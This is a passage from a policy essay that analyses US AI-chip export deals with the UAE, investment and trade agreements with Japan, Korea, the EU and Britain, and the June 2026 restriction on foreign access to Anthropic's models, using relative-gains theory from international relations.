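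The war has probably taken away the UAE's main attraction, speed. Just Security estimates that connecting a 100-megawatt data center took about 22 months there before the war, compared with 24 in the United States. A six-month delay would turn that two-month lead into a four-month lag. Together with shipping problems and war insurance, that delay would probably push returns below those of an American site. American companies would then have less reason to move computing power to the Gulf, whatever the export rules allowed.

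### What Washington gave away and what it got

Even before the war, Trump administration officials and members of Congress questioned building such a large site abroad, particularly in a country with close business ties to China. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, replied that the policy "boxes China out of the Middle East" and that Biden's restrictions had driven Gulf states toward Chinese suppliers. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) similarly argues that the sales tie the Gulf to American technology.

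Huawei was a weak competitor in 2025. According to The Star, it was offering Emirati customers a few thousand older chips and remote access to better systems in China. Sacks took the offer as a reason to hurry, but some of his colleagues concluded that Huawei could not offer much more. His colleagues' view seems stronger for 2025, because a few thousand old chips could not have filled even 200 megawatts. Sacks's argument is stronger for later years, since a country that has built its software and training around Nvidia would find it expensive to switch.

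The campus moves computing power offshore only if American companies would otherwise have built that capacity at home. If Oracle could not find enough electricity in Texas, for example, a site in Abu Dhabi adds to its capacity rather than replacing an American site. The matching requirement is supposed to make up for any loss by bringing Emirati money into American data centers, but they may lack electricity rather than money. In that case, Emirati investors would mostly replace other investors in projects that would have gone ahead anyway.

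Some officials also thought the administration got too little in return for the chips, especially on China. Before Trump's trip, it had at one point planned to approve about 100,000 chips a year, but it raised this to 500,000. Just Security made a similar complaint about the July 2026 rule, arguing that the UAE appeared to have made no new security commitments and no visible concessions on China or Russia. BIS could point only to the UAE's reaffirmed promise of matching investment. According to *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (Combs, 2026), Core42's chief executive called some of the commentary inaccurate and said the new status would strengthen security.

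The most concrete objection was that the licenses had limited Chinese companies' remote use of Emirati data centers, and that dropping the licenses removed those limits. BIS closed part of this gap in November 2026, when it began requiring licenses worldwide for data centers with large Chinese customers. So four months earlier, Washington had been willing to give up a protection against leakage to reward a partner.

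Private interest may also explain the deals. Four days before Trump's inauguration, companies tied to Sheikh Tahnoon reportedly bought 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company, for $500 million. The Senate Banking Democrats' *American National Security for Sale* lists ten later decisions that benefited the UAE, including the chip approvals, and suggests a possible "pay to play" scheme. The report comes from the president's opponents, and the order of events does not prove that the money influenced any decision. If it did, the deals would be poor evidence of how the United States weighs a partner's gains, because the people deciding would have gained from them personally.

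### The reaction of allies

Treaty allies had less reason to resent the Gulf's chip allotment than its size suggests, because once the three-tier rule was gone, companies in Germany, Japan or Poland could buy as many chips as Nvidia would sell them. The July rule gave G42 nearly the same access as a German company already had. But an ally might still have to wait longer if Nvidia filled Gulf orders first. And since November 2026, a Japanese company has needed a license to equip a data center in Malaysia, while G42 can equip one in Abu Dhabi without a license.

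In Italy, Il Foglio's *Trump lifts the ban on chip exports to the UAE* (2026) criticized the July rule over the risk from China, noting that the rule has no public limit on quantity and that G42's data centers had been full of Chinese technology until two years before. This objection is about leakage to China, and it would apply less to an American cloud company operating in Abu Dhabi.

Some allied companies share in the Gulf's gains. Japan's SoftBank is a partner in Stargate UAE, and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, is helping finance a Paris data center for France's Mistral. Other US partners in the Middle East have a clearer grievance. Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* (2026) pointed out that neither Israel nor Saudi Arabia has the UAE's new status. Only eight months earlier, Saudi Arabia had received the same authorization as the UAE. Just Security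 expects Israel and Saudi Arabia to ask for equal treatment.

### Could a state that minds relative gains have signed?

Even a government that cared a great deal about relative gains could have signed these deals, although they helped a partner gain an enormous amount of computing power. They are therefore not clear evidence against the realist claim. Suppose each side's gain in Grieco's formula is the computing power it adds, in millions of H100-equivalents. If the chips are counted by location, the matched deal gives each side 5. With no gap between the two sides, the deal is worth 5 to Washington whatever the value of k, the weight it puts on relative gains. Without matching sites, the deal would be worth −5k. If the chips are counted by the companies that receive them, the Abu Dhabi campus alone gives the American side 4 and the Emirati side 1, so a higher k makes the deal more attractive.

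A relative-gains motive explains the matching requirement better than it explains any other part of the deal. Suppose the UAE had offered to build 8 at home and 6 in the United States. A government that looked only at its own gains would prefer this to 5 and 5. One with a k above 0.5 would refuse, because the gap of 2 reduces the offer's value to 6 − 2k, which is then less than 5. The signed terms rule out such an offer. However, matching also helps Washington secure the promised investment, since it can hold back chips until the money arrives, as it did in October 2025. That would be useful even to a government that did not fear Emirati power. The fact sheet on Saudi Arabia, a country with larger ambitions in some respects, contains no matching requirement.

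American control explains more of the pattern than the size of anyone's gain does. Washington accepted millions of chips in Abu Dhabi as long as American companies would run most of them, and it gave G42 only a temporary exemption while it asked the company to become American. Tucker's model would also predict that Washington would worry little about selling finished chips to a partner so far behind in making them.

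Gowa's argument about security externalities fits the July 2026 change even better. During the war the UAE supported the American campaign and came under Iranian fire, which made it more useful to Washington and less likely to align with China. BIS then relaxed its rules, citing that support.

The Emirati government accepted a deal in which American companies would receive four times as many chips as G42. Its officials complained about slow approvals, according to The Star, and said their concern was getting the chips at all. In public they embraced the dependence. *UAE doubles down on US tech and AI ambitions amid Iran war* (Essaid, 2026) quotes the ambassador as saying "We are not hedging" when the first shipment arrived. But *US-UAE AI working group's first meeting 'deepens alignment'* (The National, 2026) reports that at that meeting, in March 2026, Emirati officials had also insisted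 on keeping their decisions sovereign. Just Security interprets the investment in Mistral's data center as a way to keep options outside the American and Chinese systems. The Gulf's reliance on one chip company is also a risk. By November, *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE and Saudi* (Hancock, 2026) was warning that turmoil at Nvidia could complicate the region's plans.

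## Investment and purchases in return for access: Japan, Korea, the EU and Britain, from July 2025

Most treaty allies could buy American AI chips freely once the three-tier rule was gone, so in the summer of 2025 they bargained mainly for access to American customers. In July, President Trump threatened Japan and South Korea with tariffs of 25 percent and the EU with 30 percent. By the end of the month, each had separately negotiated a 15 percent tariff on most goods in return for different commitments. Japan and South Korea promised to invest in the United States, while the EU promised both to invest and to buy American products. The deals involved AI because Washington wanted its allies to pay for AI chips, chip factories and power plants for data centers, among other things.

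### Japan's $550 billion

Japan and the United States agreed in a *Memorandum of Understanding* on September 4, 2025, that Japan would invest $550 billion in the United States by January 19, 2029, the day before Trump's term ends. A committee with members from both countries gives advice, a second committee under the US commerce secretary recommends projects, and the American president selects from those recommended. Japan then has at least 45 business days to pay. The United States manages the company that holds each investment.

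Japan can refuse to fund a project, but it then loses the interest part of its priority payments until the United States has received extra money equal to the sum Japan withheld, and the president may raise tariffs on Japanese goods to any rate. The president chooses where the money goes. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CNBC that the president had "complete discretion" over this, according to The Japan Times (2025). The agreement is not legally binding, and either side can end it by written notice, so Japan's main reason to pay is the threat of tariffs.

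In return, the American committee should choose Japanese suppliers over comparable foreign ones where it can, which puts a Japanese turbine maker ahead of a German one, for example. South Korea later obtained a similar preference for its own suppliers. These preferences give both countries' companies an advantage over those of other allies, but not over American companies.

### Dividing the profits of one project

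Suppose Japan puts $10 billion into a chip factory at 5 percent interest, and the factory earns $1.6 billion a year for 30 years, after operating costs. Each year Japan is due a twentieth of its investment plus interest on what remains, and any shortfall carries over to later years. The two governments split the earnings evenly until each has received the amount due to Japan. The United States gets 90 percent of anything above that, and Japan gets 10 percent.

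In this example, Japan's half is just about enough to recover the investment in 20 years. Ignoring taxes, the payments in billions of dollars are:

| | Each year, years 1 to 20 | Each year, years 21 to 30 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.80 | 1.44 | 30.4 |
| Japan | 0.80 | 0.16 | 17.6 |

A more profitable factory would reach the 90–10 split sooner. If it earned $2.4 billion in the first year, the two sides would split the first $2 billion evenly, because Japan would be due $0.5 billion of principal and $0.5 billion of interest. The United States would take $0.36 billion of the remaining $0.4 billion. A factory that earned only $1 billion a year would be much worse for Japan than for the United States. Japan's half would cover only the interest, so Japan would never get its $10 billion back, while the United States would collect $0.5 billion a year without having put in any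 cash.

At a 5 percent discount rate, Japan's receipts in the table are worth about $10.4 billion at the start, and the United States' receipts $14.2 billion. After subtracting its investment, Japan gains $0.4 billion. The United States gains $14.2 billion, less whatever it spends on the land, permits and power it is supposed to help arrange. In Grieco's formula, a sensitivity coefficient of only 0.03 would lead Japan to refuse this deal.

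However, Japan's acceptance does not prove that its coefficient is below that threshold, because refusing would have meant higher tariffs. As Lieshout argued, a state compares a lopsided deal with having no deal. If refusing this project would have cost Japan $5 billion in tariffs, funding it leaves Japan $5.4 billion better off than refusing. The gap between the American and Japanese gains then shrinks to $8.8 billion, and the threshold rises to about 0.6. The tariff threat made the uneven split acceptable to Japan, so the agreement fits Krasner's account of a strong state dictating terms.

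### South Korea's better terms

South Korea signed its investment memorandum with the United States in November 2025, ten weeks after Japan, and got more protection. The Asia Business Daily's *Memorandum of Understanding on US-Korea Strategic Investment* (2025) divides South Korea's $350 billion into $200 billion of investment, with nearly the same profit split as Japan's, and $150 billion for shipbuilding. Korean companies keep the profits from the shipbuilding part, which also includes loans and guarantees.

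The American president again selects the projects, but the committee may recommend only "commercially reasonable" ones, which are those it believes in good faith will repay the investment. Korea also pays no more than $20 billion a year, according to the Korea Economic Institute's *The $350 Billion MOU Moves Forward After South Korea Passes Investment Act* (2026). In June 2026 Seoul added its own requirement that Korea's expected share of a project's returns cover all its principal and interest, as Yang reported in *$200B Korea-US strategic investment to require full principal and interest recovery* (2026). The factory that earns $1 billion a year would not meet this requirement.

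These terms protect Korea from losing money but do not narrow its gap with the United States once the investment has paid off. If the Korean government had mainly resented the 90 percent American share, it would have fought to reduce it.

South Korea and the United States spent most of 2026 arguing about how to carry out their investment deal. In January Trump threatened to raise tariffs to 25 percent because the Korean parliament had not passed the necessary law, according to the Korea Economic Institute's *Understanding the $350 Billion MOU Putting Seoul Under Pressure*. Parliament passed it in March. In September the first project, a gas-fired power plant in Encinal, Texas, stalled over rising costs and ownership, according to Nam's *Korea's 1st US investment project stalled over unclear terms* (2026). Osterberg notes in *Continued Anticipation for Strategic Projects Under the U.S.-South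 Korea Investment MOU* that the agreement calls for "U.S. ownership" without specifying whether the owner must be the government or could be a Korean company's American subsidiary.

Washington and Seoul announced the plant on September 30. It will cost $22.3 billion and have a capacity of 6,472 megawatts, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The agreement followed a long quarrel over terms that will bind both sides for decades, as Fearon's bargaining model predicts.

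Osterberg thinks the ownership terms suit power plants better than chip factories. One company can own a power plant while another runs it, but a chipmaker wants to own its factory to protect its technology. Chipmakers can also raise money cheaply elsewhere while investors are eager to finance AI. American ownership may therefore have kept Korean chip factories out of the program even though Washington wanted them. If so, the demand for control reduced cooperation, and there is no sign that Washington feared what Korean chipmakers would earn.

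### What the two allies had paid by late 2026

Japan had made slow progress by the end of September 2026. 春夏冬 (2026), in *対米投資のJBIC事業規模10兆円、財務省が圧縮を論点に 融資承諾は見込み総額の約8.4％*, reports finance ministry figures showing about $11 billion of agreed loans for five projects, or 2 percent of the $550 billion. To reach the full sum on time, Japan would have to commit nearly $20 billion a month after that. More than half of the $11 billion is for a gas-fired power plant in Ohio. Most of the rest is for two more, in Pennsylvania and Texas, with small amounts for crude-oil exports and synthetic diamonds.

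Some of this money comes from American banks. Citibank and JPMorgan joined the state-owned Japan Bank for International Cooperation (JBIC) in lending $4.61 billion for the Pennsylvania and Texas plants, according to Jiji Press' *JBIC, 2 American Banks to Lend 4.6 B. Dollars for U.S. Projects* (2026). JBIC's share of the $11 billion is about $3.7 billion.

Two more announced projects bring the expected total to about $130 billion. One is for small nuclear reactors in Tennessee and Alabama, and the other is for two chip factories in New York. The American company GlobalFoundries will lead the New York project, with Tokyo Electron among the suppliers and Japan's Renesas among the customers, according to Tuoi Tre News' *U.S. chip project significant for Japan-U.S. AI edge* (2026). The first factory will cost about $10 billion, and the two together up to $21 billion. Japan's trade minister, Ryosei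 Akazawa, said the project would help both countries secure a competitive advantage in AI.

In October the Japanese finance ministry questioned JBIC's plan to handle about ¥10 trillion of investment in the United States in the next fiscal year, because lending had fallen behind. Members of its advisory panel had asked how JBIC would monitor the projects, what would happen if one stalled, and how Japan's economy would benefit, which are all questions about absolute gains. Japanese law also lets JBIC lend only where repayment is certain, and the agreement with Washington leaves both countries' laws in force.

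By early October, Korea had made its first payment, $2.4 billion for the Texas plant. The payment did little to ease US trade pressure, as Ko describes in *Korea begins US investment but trade pressure persists* (2026). Trump was pressing Seoul to join a $54 billion gas project in Alaska and threatening to double tariffs if it refused. Washington had also imposed a new 12.5 percent tariff over imports made with forced labor, exempting cars, chips and steel, which had separate tariffs. Korean officials feared that another investigation would push total tariffs above the agreed 15 percent.

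This comes close to Fearon's first condition for relative gains to block a deal, that the stronger side cannot credibly promise not to press for more later, but it did not block this one. In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs Trump had imposed under an emergency-powers law, yet both allies kept their promises. Car tariffs were imposed under a different law, and Washington could replace the tariffs the Court had struck down.

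### The EU's promise to buy chips

The European Commission's *Joint Statement on a United States-European Union framework* (2025), issued on August 21, states that the EU "intends to purchase at least $40 billion worth of US AI chips" for its computing centers. The EU also plans to adopt security requirements in line with American ones to keep technology from leaking. Once these are in place, the United States will "endeavour to facilitate" chip exports. The United States also said it intended to cap tariffs on European semiconductors at 15 percent.

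Stan (2026), in *Japan says progress made on $550B pact*, describes the EU's $40 billion chip promise as a commitment to buy, but the German Marshall Fund (2025) notes that the framework isn't legally binding. The statement sets a deadline of 2028 for energy purchases and European investment in the United States, but none for chips. It also doesn't name a buyer, and private companies and national governments buy most of Europe's chips. Nobody can therefore say when the EU would have broken the promise, or whether a particular delivery resulted from it.

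The sum is also 6 percent of the $670 billion that the biggest American technology companies will spend on computing clusters in 2026. Nvidia has no European rival of comparable size, so European data centers would probably have bought many of these chips without a trade deal. The promise gave Trump a figure to announce, but if they would have bought the chips anyway, it hardly changed what either side gained.

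The security requirements matter more. According to Nextgov's *US and EU agree to trade framework prioritizing secure chip sales* (2025), an EU official called them a key term of the deal. They address leakage, as do the checks that Washington asked of the UAE. For the EU, agreeing to them was also a way to guard against a return of the caps on seventeen of its members. Trump's threat days later to restrict chips over digital rules showed that they gave the EU little protection.

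### Tariffs on chips

In August 2025 Trump said he would impose a tariff of about 100 percent on imported chips, with an exemption for companies that built factories in the United States. The tariff he imposed in January 2026 was 25 percent and applied only to certain advanced chips, such as Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI308. Chips for American data centers, research, startups and repairs were exempt.

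The tariff fell mainly on chips made in Taiwan and bound for China. The new licensing policy required these chips to pass through the United States for testing, which allowed Washington to collect a quarter of their value. A Japanese cloud company that bought the same chips directly from Taiwan paid no tariff, because they never entered the United States.

Washington used the threat of a broader tariff to bargain over where companies build. In January 2026 it agreed with Taiwan that chipmakers building factories in America could import up to 2.5 times the planned capacity free of chip tariffs during construction, and 1.5 times the new capacity afterward. The same week, Lutnick said that memory makers could build in America or pay a 100 percent tariff, a threat aimed at Samsung and SK Hynix.

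The exemption favors production in the United States rather than American companies, since Taiwan's TSMC can qualify as easily as Intel. It can still do an ally serious harm. When TSMC builds a factory in Arizona instead of Taiwan, jobs and know-how move to the United States, which also becomes less dependent on Taiwan. TSMC may gain from the exemption while Taiwan loses. But Washington offered easier terms to companies that expanded in America, and it would hardly have done that if it feared Taiwanese chipmakers' progress.

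South Korea's agreement explicitly requires that its chips face terms no less favorable than those for Taiwan, which The Asia Business Daily calls its main competitor. Korean companies would lose sales if American customers had to pay a tariff on Korean chips but not on Taiwanese ones. Seoul therefore had reason to ask for the clause even with a sensitivity coefficient of zero, meaning that it did not care whether Taiwan gained more.

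### Technology agreements with Britain, Japan and Korea

Britain and the United States reached a technology agreement during Trump's state visit in September 2025, promising to work together on AI, quantum computing and nuclear energy. At the same time, American companies announced about £31 billion of investment in Britain, including £22 billion from Microsoft. Japan and South Korea signed similar agreements with the United States in October. These two agreements are non-binding and cover research, exports and lighter AI regulation, according to the National Association of Manufacturers.

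In December 2025 Washington suspended the British agreement. American officials were unhappy with Britain's digital services tax, its food standards and the slow progress of wider trade talks. Britain had signed a text that made the agreement's operation conditional on progress in those talks.

The suspension reduced cooperation, at least for a time, by holding up joint research that would have benefited both countries. It did not stop the companies' investments, which were separate. Washington asked for concessions on food and taxes. If it had feared British progress in AI, it would have demanded something that slowed that progress. It could withhold research cooperation with little loss to itself because Britain seemed to want it more.

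### Selling complete AI systems and securing supplies

Washington also wanted allies to buy more than chips. In July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to create the American AI Exports program. Under the program, groups of companies propose a full package of chips, servers, cloud services, data systems, models, security and applications, and name the countries they want to sell it to. The government can support the packages it selects with loans, guarantees, insurance and diplomatic help. A hospital system in an allied country might then borrow from an American agency to buy American diagnostic software that runs on an American model and American chips.

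The program is hard to reconcile with fear of allies' gains, because it offers them the technology on easier terms, whereas the three-tier rule had tried to keep much of it at home. But it does raise the risk of dependence. A country that buys chips from one supplier can still use a model from another, but a hospital that has bought the whole package would have to replace several parts at once if Washington cut it off. In February 2026 the White House announced an initiative to include partner countries' own companies in the packages, which would leave allies some of the revenue and perhaps some control.

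In the Pax Silica declaration of December 2025, the United States and its partners agreed to cooperate on the AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips and data centers. The first signatories included Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. The Netherlands and the UAE took part in the founding meeting but did not sign that day. Qatar and the UAE joined in January 2026, and India in February.

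The declaration is non-binding and does not divide any money or chips among its members. It mainly addresses dependence on China, especially for minerals, so each member gains when another opens a mine or a refinery outside China. Gowa expects states to welcome their allies' gains in this situation. The group is also easy to join and leave, as Grieco would expect. The harder disputes start when members must decide who pays for a refinery that cannot compete with Chinese prices.

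### American buyers first

The investment deals and tariffs raised the price that allies paid for access. The Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence (GAIN AI) Act would have given American customers priority over foreign ones, even if the foreign ones paid more. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, proposed it in 2025, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, supported it. A chipmaker applying for an export license would have had to certify that it had offered the chips to American customers first and that none of them were still waiting for an order.

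The early proposal stated a general policy of restricting exports of advanced chips while American buyers were waiting for them. Suppose Nvidia has 100,000 chips to sell, American companies want 90,000 and Japanese companies want 30,000. If Nvidia fills the same fraction of every order, the American companies get 75,000 and the Japanese companies get 25,000. With an American right of first refusal, the American companies get all 90,000 and the Japanese companies get 10,000, so the whole shortage of 20,000 falls on the Japanese companies.

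This is pure home preference, but it need not come from fear of Japan's gains. A government that cared only about American buyers would also want the extra 15,000 chips for them. It would stop giving them priority once they had all the chips they wanted, whereas a government worried about relative gains would still hold chips back from Japan.

The Senate included the act in its version of the annual defense bill in October 2025. By then the debate was mostly about sales to China and other countries under an American arms embargo. Supporters argued that startups and universities should not have to wait for chips while Nvidia supplied a rival. Microsoft and Amazon, both major chip buyers, backed the act. Nvidia replied that it never deprived American customers to serve foreign ones, and that the act would restrict competition worldwide to solve a problem that did not exist. David Sacks, the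 White House's AI adviser, also opposed it.

If Nvidia's first argument is true, its second is weaker, because a right of first refusal does little harm when every American order is filled anyway. But a foreign customer planning a data center two years ahead would have had to consider the risk of an American shortage, and might have looked for another supplier. Allies could also have copied the rule. South Korean companies supply most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, and a Korean law that put Korean buyers first would have hurt Nvidia badly.

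Congress dropped the act from the final defense bill in December 2025. The split between companies that buy chips and companies that sell them explains this better than any change of opinion about allies. A month later, the BIS rule on chip sales to China adopted part of the idea by protecting supplies for American buyers, but not for allied ones.

Later bills mostly dropped the requirement to serve American buyers first. The AI OVERWATCH Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in January 2026, would let Congress block sales of advanced chips to China much as it can block arms sales. Blocking a sale to China leaves more chips for Japanese and German buyers as well as American ones. The GAIN AI Act's original policy, by contrast, would have treated China, Japan and Germany all as competitors for American supply.

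## Who may use the strongest American models, April to December 2026

A developer with enough computing power can serve the same model to American and Japanese customers at once, so an ally's access to a model need not take anything away from American users. A chip that goes to a Japanese company, however, is unavailable to American companies.

In April 2026 the American developer Anthropic withheld its model Claude Mythos Preview from the public. The model was unusually good at finding security flaws in software, and Anthropic feared what attackers would do with it. The company first gave it to roughly 50 partners in a program called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software before other developers had similar models. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

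### Access to Mythos before June

Britain was among the first allies to get access to Anthropic's Mythos model. Its AI Security Institute tested the model and found it better than earlier ones at simulating multi-step cyberattacks, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic to extend Project Glasswing access to UK financial institutions*. On April 16, Anthropic's head for Britain and northern Europe, Pip White, promised British banks access within a week (Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026)). The banks seem to have waited longer. CX Today quotes Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, as saying that they "don't have access to Mythos at the moment." The same article reports that OpenAI had given nine of them its own cybersecurity model.

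The EU was further behind in getting access to Mythos. According to ActuIA's *Claude Mythos* (2026), Anthropic had briefed the Bank of England on the danger, but the European Central Bank had to warn its banks without an equivalent briefing. On April 28 a European Commission spokesman confirmed that the Commission still had no access. Euro-area finance ministers, the central bank and several member states demanded it. Mythos had found flaws in systems that European banks and governments used every day, but no European institution could see the findings (The Next Web, 2026).

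The ministers had good reason to complain even if they did not care how much Americans gained. A flaw that an American company has found but a German bank has not repaired endangers the bank. Britain's head start could increase the danger. If British banks repaired a flaw in April and German banks in June, the German banks would be the easier target for two months. Falling behind an ally in cybersecurity can cause a direct loss, so even a government with a sensitivity coefficient of zero would want to keep up.

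Anthropic chose the partners, but the White House had influence over the choice well before it issued any order. In late April it told the company that it opposed adding about 70 organizations, citing security and computing capacity, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Anthropic replied that "Compute is not a constraint" and that it was discussing additional partners with the government (Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026)). If capacity had been short, new users could have slowed down existing ones, and the two groups would have had to share a limited supply, as with chips. If Anthropic was right about capacity, only the security objection remained.

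The objection did not last. At the end of May, Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, would be the first EU body to join Glasswing, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). On June 2, after several weeks of work with the US government and others, the company announced about 150 new partners in more than 15 countries. The new partners included NATO, Samsung, SK Telecom and South Korea's internet security agency, according to CPO Magazine.

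The expansion was twice as large as the one the White House had opposed a month earlier, and it included organizations from several allied countries. A government that wanted to keep the benefits at home would probably not have accepted it. Anthropic had also picked organizations on which many others depend. It estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people, so Americans would benefit when a foreign partner repaired its software. Gowa argued that states should welcome their allies' gains because of side effects like this one.

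### The order of June 12 and its withdrawal

On June 9 Anthropic released two newer models built on similar foundations. It released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards against misuse, and Mythos 5 only to trusted partners (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks*). The American government and Britain's AI Security Institute had both helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the preceding weeks.

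Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter in response to a report that users could get around Fable 5's safeguards. He required a license before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, could use either model in the United States or abroad. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationalities in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available, so partners that had the older Mythos Preview should have been able to keep using it.

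| Period in 2026 | Customers of Fable 5 | Customers of Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 to 12 | The public | Trusted partners |
| June 12 to 26 | None | None |
| June 26 to 30 | None | More than 100 American institutions |
| From July 1 | The public | Selected organizations, with wider access under discussion |

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain Anthropic's models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic calls the directive a misunderstanding and argues that the reported weakness was too minor to justify a recall. The company's technical staff met officials almost daily.

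On June 26 a second letter let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to a list of American companies and government agencies. *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) puts the number at more than 100 institutions. On June 30 Lutnick lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work out procedures with the government for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to restore the controls if Anthropic broke its promises or circumstances changed.

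### An export without a shipment

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which BIS can send to tell a single company that it needs a license. Such a letter takes effect immediately, without the public comment that a new rule normally requires. BIS had used these letters before to block sales of advanced chips to China.

The letter cited as legal grounds a part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a BIS regulation on goods that might reach military intelligence users in certain countries. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) found no precedent for using these grounds to require a license for every foreigner worldwide. Harvard Law Review also described it as odd to cite the BIS regulation, which was written for users from a defined set of countries.

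Lawyers disputed whether Anthropic had exported anything. A customer in Tokyo types a request and receives an answer, but the model stays on Anthropic's servers. BIS had said in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely in this way is not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill that would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests many lawmakers thought it had none. The withdrawn three-tier rule had covered only model weights, which someone could copy and take abroad.

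Four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick on June 18 to explain the legal basis for the order. In their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026), they also asked whether other public models had the same capability and whether their developers would receive similar letters. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority.

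For allies, the legal question determines how quickly Washington can cut them off. If BIS refuses to license more chips for Poland, the chips already in Polish data centers keep running, but a Polish company that rents a model can lose access the same evening, as the June order showed. The supplier therefore has more power over its customers with models than with chips, although switching to another model is easier than rebuilding a data center.

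### The allies' answer

The Commission responded on Sunday, June 14, warning that American controls "should not be discriminatory" against partners (Euronews, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026). The next day Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology sovereignty, called Europe "an economic opportunity, not a security risk" (Xinhua, *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut*, 2026). The Commission had made the same argument against the chip caps in January 2025.

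The complaint about discrimination was about relative treatment, since the order as written let Americans keep using the models. But the Commission asked for European access and did not ask Washington to cut off Americans as well. European officials were no happier when Anthropic cut Americans off anyway, although a government concerned only with the gap between American and European access would have preferred Anthropic's worldwide shutdown to the original order.

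The G7 leaders met at Evian, France, that week. Euronews' *AI takes centre stage at G7* (2026) describes the allies as unsettled and afraid of an American "kill switch." On June 17, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen told the leaders and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the United States and the EU used each other's technology and had connected financial systems, so it was in their "mutual interest" that Europeans could safely use the best models, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *EU chief says Europe, US need to be 'strong partners in AI'*.

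Von der Leyen was appealing to the same benefit that made the June expansion of Glasswing sensible for Washington. If a large German bank fails after a cyberattack, American banks that lent to it also lose money. Her argument was strongest for defensive work on shared systems and weaker for ordinary commercial use, where Fable 5 might help a German carmaker compete against an American one.

ENISA's case shows how uncertain a promise of access could be. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* says the EU had negotiated access for the agency in early June, while Hürriyet Daily News says the talks were still going on when the order came. EU and Anthropic officials planned to continue the talks in San Francisco on June 18. By then, Anthropic needed an American license to give European officials the new models, whatever it had agreed with the Commission.

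The order also barred people who were helping the United States, including Anthropic's foreign researchers and the British officials who had tested Fable 5. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, pointed out that such a ban could exclude some of the people needed to fix the problem. The German Marshall Fund counted more than 100 American and allied cybersecurity experts who asked Washington to lift the restrictions. It found that trust between American and allied experts survived, but that the order pushed allied governments to discuss how they would manage without guaranteed access.

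### What the order was aimed at

Washington might have wanted to keep allies away from the models because it objected to their gains or because it feared leaks. Suppose Mythos 5 adds 10 points to American security if only Americans use it. If allies use it too, their security rises by 6 points and America's by another 1.2, because American companies run some of the same software as the allies. A government that looks only at its own gains will share the model, since 11.2 is more than 10.

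Grieco's formula counts a lead over a partner as a benefit, so keeping the model at home is worth 10 + 10k to Washington and sharing it is worth 11.2 + 5.2k, where k is the weight Washington puts on the gap. Washington would exclude its allies if k were above 0.25, which is a low threshold. But this threshold applies only to a government that wants to be as far ahead as possible. A government that only fears falling behind has no reason to exclude anyone in this example, because it gains more than its allies either way.

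Even when k is zero, the risk of leakage can lead Washington to the same decision. If allied access created a 3 percent chance that a rival would use the model to do damage worth 60, the expected loss would be 1.8, more than the 1.2 that Washington gains from sharing. Better safeguards that reduced the chance to 1 percent would cut the expected loss to 0.6 and make sharing worthwhile again, but they would not reassure a government that disliked its allies' progress.

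Lutnick lifted the order after Anthropic strengthened its safeguards and promised to cooperate. He asked nothing of Britain, Japan or the EU, whose companies regained access to Fable 5 on the same day as American ones. This fits a concern about misuse and is hard to reconcile with a policy meant to hold allies back.

Leakage to China does not explain the order's scope very well, though. A policy aimed only at China and the other countries of concern would have named them, as the regulation cited in the letter does. A wider ban might keep a Chinese agent from opening an account through a company in London, but the same agent could use a company in Chicago, which the order did not cover. A ban on foreign nationals also would not have removed the weakness in Fable 5's safeguards, since an American criminal could have exploited it too.

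The order makes more sense if the government mainly wanted Anthropic to take Fable 5 offline. David Sacks, who had by then left his post as White House AI adviser, said that officials had asked the company to fix the problem or withdraw the model, that it refused, and that the order was a last resort. On this account, the government used export controls because they worked quickly, though they can apply only to exports and foreigners. The order treated allies the same as rivals because the controls did not distinguish between them, and officials did not take the time to add a distinction.

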